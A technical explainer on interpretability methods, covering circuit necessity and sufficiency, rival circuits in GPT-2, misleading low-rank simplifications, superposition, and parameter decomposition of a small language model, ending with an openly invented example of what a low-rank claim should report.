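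The two kinds of test can give different results for the same part. If a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in an otherwise broken model does nothing. If either is enough, breaking one does nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back, as with the interchangeable components in the section on truncation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls these AND-like and OR-like circuits. A study that uses only one kind of test will miss parts in one of the two cases.

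A network can contain many different sets of components that are each enough to compute its function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these sets in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of valid readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Perfect accuracy is a loose requirement for a function with four possible inputs, so a stricter measure would rule out some of these. Training the network on several functions at once also lowered the number.

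A language model can also have different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They trained a mask to select a circuit from the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's heads and MLP layers, setting unselected connections to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

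Removing the first circuit and keeping the rest of the model left accuracy at 46 percent, about the same as guessing between two names. This is odd, because the rest of the model included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, and that circuit scored 100 percent alone. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. If the latter, the second circuit would show one way the model can solve the task after heavy editing, which is weaker evidence of how it normally solves it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rival mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but a search over so many connections could also find a combination that the intact model never uses.

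Rival sets don't always exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections cut the circuit's faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 lowered it far less. A second search that excluded the original circuit found no strong replacement.

A set of components may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and layers passed necessity tests, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as the tasks they were found for. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but few of the neurons recurred within the same task.

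Ranking spectral components by singular value always gives the same set, so it is easy to overlook other sets that would also be enough. To look for them, one can exclude each chosen component in turn and test whether an unchosen one can replace it.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

The agreement example depended on sentences in which two features always matched. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar failure in trained transformers.

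Their first models had two blocks, one attention head per block and a width of 32. They trained them on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The test was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket, which requires finding the right opening bracket. There were several sets of test strings:

- new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, with different bracket types
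- strings with new patterns, split into short and long ones
- strings with deeper nesting than any in training

To simplify a model, they collected the second head's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and took the SVD of all these vectors together. They then projected every key and query onto the top k directions before computing attention. This restricts the head's QK matrix to rank k.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On deeper nesting, the original was correct about 75 percent of the time. A version with eight dimensions sometimes failed at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

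The reason seems to be that the strongest directions carried coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That was enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The simplification deleted the weaker directions, which carried the finer differences between depths. Fitting the SVD on more varied strings might help, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, a feature can be important for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variance.

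Another simplification used no data and made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone studying the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

The effect also appeared in four-block models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Reducing one head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16 generally preserved more of the original model's correct predictions on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. For one head, which seems to be an induction head, agreement with the original model was 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on a new language. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because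 the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

The models were small, and the study simplified single heads. Still, an approximation with four components was nearly perfect on held-out strings but misrepresented how the model generalises. Testing on held-out text from the same source doesn't reveal this kind of error.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition separates the matrix from the mechanism even when the match is exact on every input. Suppose a model stores three features in a plane as directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

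f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The matrix W with these three columns turns a list of feature values into a point in the plane. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the point is f₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so a later layer recovers all three values exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer recovers only half the true value of each active feature. This works well when features are rarely active together.

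Elhage and colleagues made this idea well known in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features, most of them zero, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. In some of these networks, the vectors representing the features formed the corners of regular polygons.

The SVD of W has two components because the plane has two dimensions. WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so both singular values are √1.5, or about 1.22. Because they are equal, the choice of directions is arbitrary. If the first output direction is f₁, the corresponding input direction is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), so the first component also responds to the other two features. The second output direction is then perpendicular to f₁ and matches no feature.

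So two components reproduce the matrix, the outputs and the behaviour exactly, but there are three features and neither component is one of them. Giving the features different lengths would break the tie and make the SVD unique, but its directions would still be perpendicular and the features wouldn't be.

### Splitting weights into parts that are rarely needed

The three features do correspond to a decomposition of W, just not the SVD. Let eᵢ be the input with only feature i active. Then

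W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ + f₃e₃ᵀ.

This decomposition has three rank-one parts for a matrix of rank two, and their output directions aren't perpendicular. If only one feature is active, two of the parts output zero and can be removed. For most choices of the two directions, every feature needs both spectral components.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so something has to select the right one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, select it by training. They allow more parts u_c v_cᵀ than the matrix's rank. For each input, a small network predicts every part's causal importance g_c, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). They then multiply each part by

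m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 gets a random strength. The training objective combines three aims:

- The unscaled parts should add up to the original matrix.
- The model with the scaled parts should give the same outputs as the original.
- The importance values should be as small as possible.

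In a network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method had 20 parts available and used five. The directions of those five parts matched the true columns almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 1.000), and their lengths were within 1 percent on average. The method also worked with 40 features in ten dimensions.

The method doesn't always split a matrix into more parts than its rank. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle of the first network, the method split it into only two parts. Nearly every input requires both parts, so dividing the matrix further would have no benefit.

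### The method on a language model

In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, extended this approach to a small language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. It decomposes all 24 of the model's attention and MLP matrices. The main change is to the test of whether parts are removable. As well as trying random strengths, the method now searches by gradient ascent for the combination of strengths that does the most damage. It also penalises parts that are needed often, because some parts had combined two unrelated jobs, one for inputs that point along v and one for inputs that point the opposite way.

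The adversarial search is meant to rule out decompositions that match the model's outputs without reflecting its computation. For example, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text that produces exactly the right output for that text and is marked as important only there. Each text would need just one part, and the match would be perfect, but the parts would only be a lookup table. Similarly, a rank-one matrix can be chosen to map any one input to any one output. If the method also requires the right output when any combination of unimportant parts is present, the lookup table fails because its other entries would interfere.

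The method could use up to 38,912 parts. The table compares the number it used (those with an average importance above one in a million) with the number of spectral components the same matrices have at full rank.

| Block | Spectral components | Parts in use | Parts needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,608 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 4,608 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 4,608 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 4,608 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
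| All | 18,432 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The decomposition used about half as many parts as spectral components, although one might expect superposition to require more. The lower count isn't evidence against superposition. The parts in use don't have to add up to the full weights, since the method treats whatever is left over as removable.

The 205 parts per token reproduce the model only roughly. The loss on held-out text was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the learned parts at full strength, and 2.94 with only the parts marked as important for each token. The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19, a level the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training compute.

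The parts marked as unimportant can't always be removed safely. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. For comparison, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports about 67 for setting every weight matrix to zero. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of unused parts in a way that would practically never happen otherwise. That seems right, but they also say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

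Even a perfect list of components would not fully explain what a layer does. The study measures how strongly one component influences another, but not what function the components compute together when they combine in a nonlinearity.

It is also unclear whether Goodfire's method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. In each trial, a language model was given four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which another part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. With parts found by Goodfire's method, the language model picked correctly 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 22 percent for Qwen3-8B. With parts found by the paper's own method, the figures were 68, 62 and 57 percent.

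The developers of a competing method made this comparison, and applying Goodfire's method to single matrices may understate how well it works. The two methods also support different claims. Cao and colleagues train their parts to reproduce the matrix's outputs and tie each part to a feature of the residual stream. They don't require the parts to add up to the weights or to still reproduce the outputs after arbitrary removals, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their parts are easier to read, but there is less reason to think that the matrix itself is divided into those parts.

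### Few in all, or many with few at a time

A low-rank explanation has few components over all inputs, while a parameter decomposition has thousands of parts, only a few of which are active on each input. This is the same distinction made earlier for directions.

A layer in a language model seems more likely to need few components for each input than few components overall. A layer that helps recall thousands of facts would need many components in total, but only a few of them to process a sentence about Paris. The evidence in earlier sections supports this, since single attention scores often depended on a handful of components while whole matrices needed dozens or hundreds.

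Labelling all ten thousand parts would take about 62 hours at the speed at which Millidge and Black labelled the components of GPT-2 Medium. Working out how the parts interact is harder, because 205 parts per token can form almost 21,000 pairs.

### What low-rank explanations are good for

The SVD is still a reasonable place to start. It takes seconds on an ordinary matrix and needs no training, while Cao and colleagues trained each of their single-matrix decompositions on two billion tokens. It also gives everyone the same components unless some singular values are equal, whereas the result of a trained decomposition depends on its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues found that too weak a penalty on importance produced several parts for one feature, while too strong a penalty made the outputs inaccurate.

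The SVD also has a known optimum, which makes negative results informative. If the best data-weighted approximation of rank 50 loses 30 percent of a matrix's squared output, every other fixed set of 50 rank-one parts loses at least as much, whether or not the parts are perpendicular. Only a method that selects different parts for different inputs can do better.

Decomposing the weights can also give guarantees that don't depend on data. Keeping only the top k components changes the output by at most sₖ₊₁, the largest discarded singular value, times the length of the input. In a model of width 768, normalised inputs have a length of about 28 once the gains are folded into the weights. If an OV matrix in that model has a sixth singular value of 0.01, five components reproduce what the head writes to within 0.28 on any text. Averaging over tokens can't increase the error, because the attention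 weights sum to one. The failure that Friedman and colleagues found can't occur at this step, although later layers could still amplify the error.

The rank also limits how much a layer can transmit. A head with five OV components can pass on at most five independent numbers from each token, whatever the text. It could still represent more than five features in those five dimensions, just as the triangle represents three features in two. But if the head copies a token's full identity, position and part of speech all at once and in any combination, all of that information has to fit into five numbers.

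### What to report

A claim that k components are enough needs a specified matrix, data, measure and tolerance. It also needs controls, a test of whether those components are necessary, a search for other sets that would also be enough, and a test on different data. The following example report uses an imagined attention head and invented numbers.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Matrix | OV product of one head in block 8, without biases; width 768, head width 64, so at most 64 components |
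| Decomposition | Data-weighted, using one million tokens of web text; components ranked by output energy |
| Test data | 100,000 other tokens of web text |
| Measure and tolerance | Average KL divergence from the original model, at most 0.01 |
| Rest of the model | Intact |
| Count | 9 components (KL 0.009); all larger counts also pass |
| Match to the matrix and outputs | 31% of the matrix's energy, 93% of the squared output |
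| Controls | No components: KL 0.045. Nine random components: 0.039 on average over 20 draws |
| Necessity | The other 55 components without these nine: KL 0.041 |
| Rival sets | Two of the nine can each be replaced by another component within the tolerance |
| Different data | On Python code, nine components give a KL of 0.031, and passing takes 22 |
| Meaning | Labels written in advance correctly predicted the effect of deletion for four of the nine |
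| Claim supported | Nine components preserve the model's behaviour on web text, but not on code, and five of them remain unexplained |
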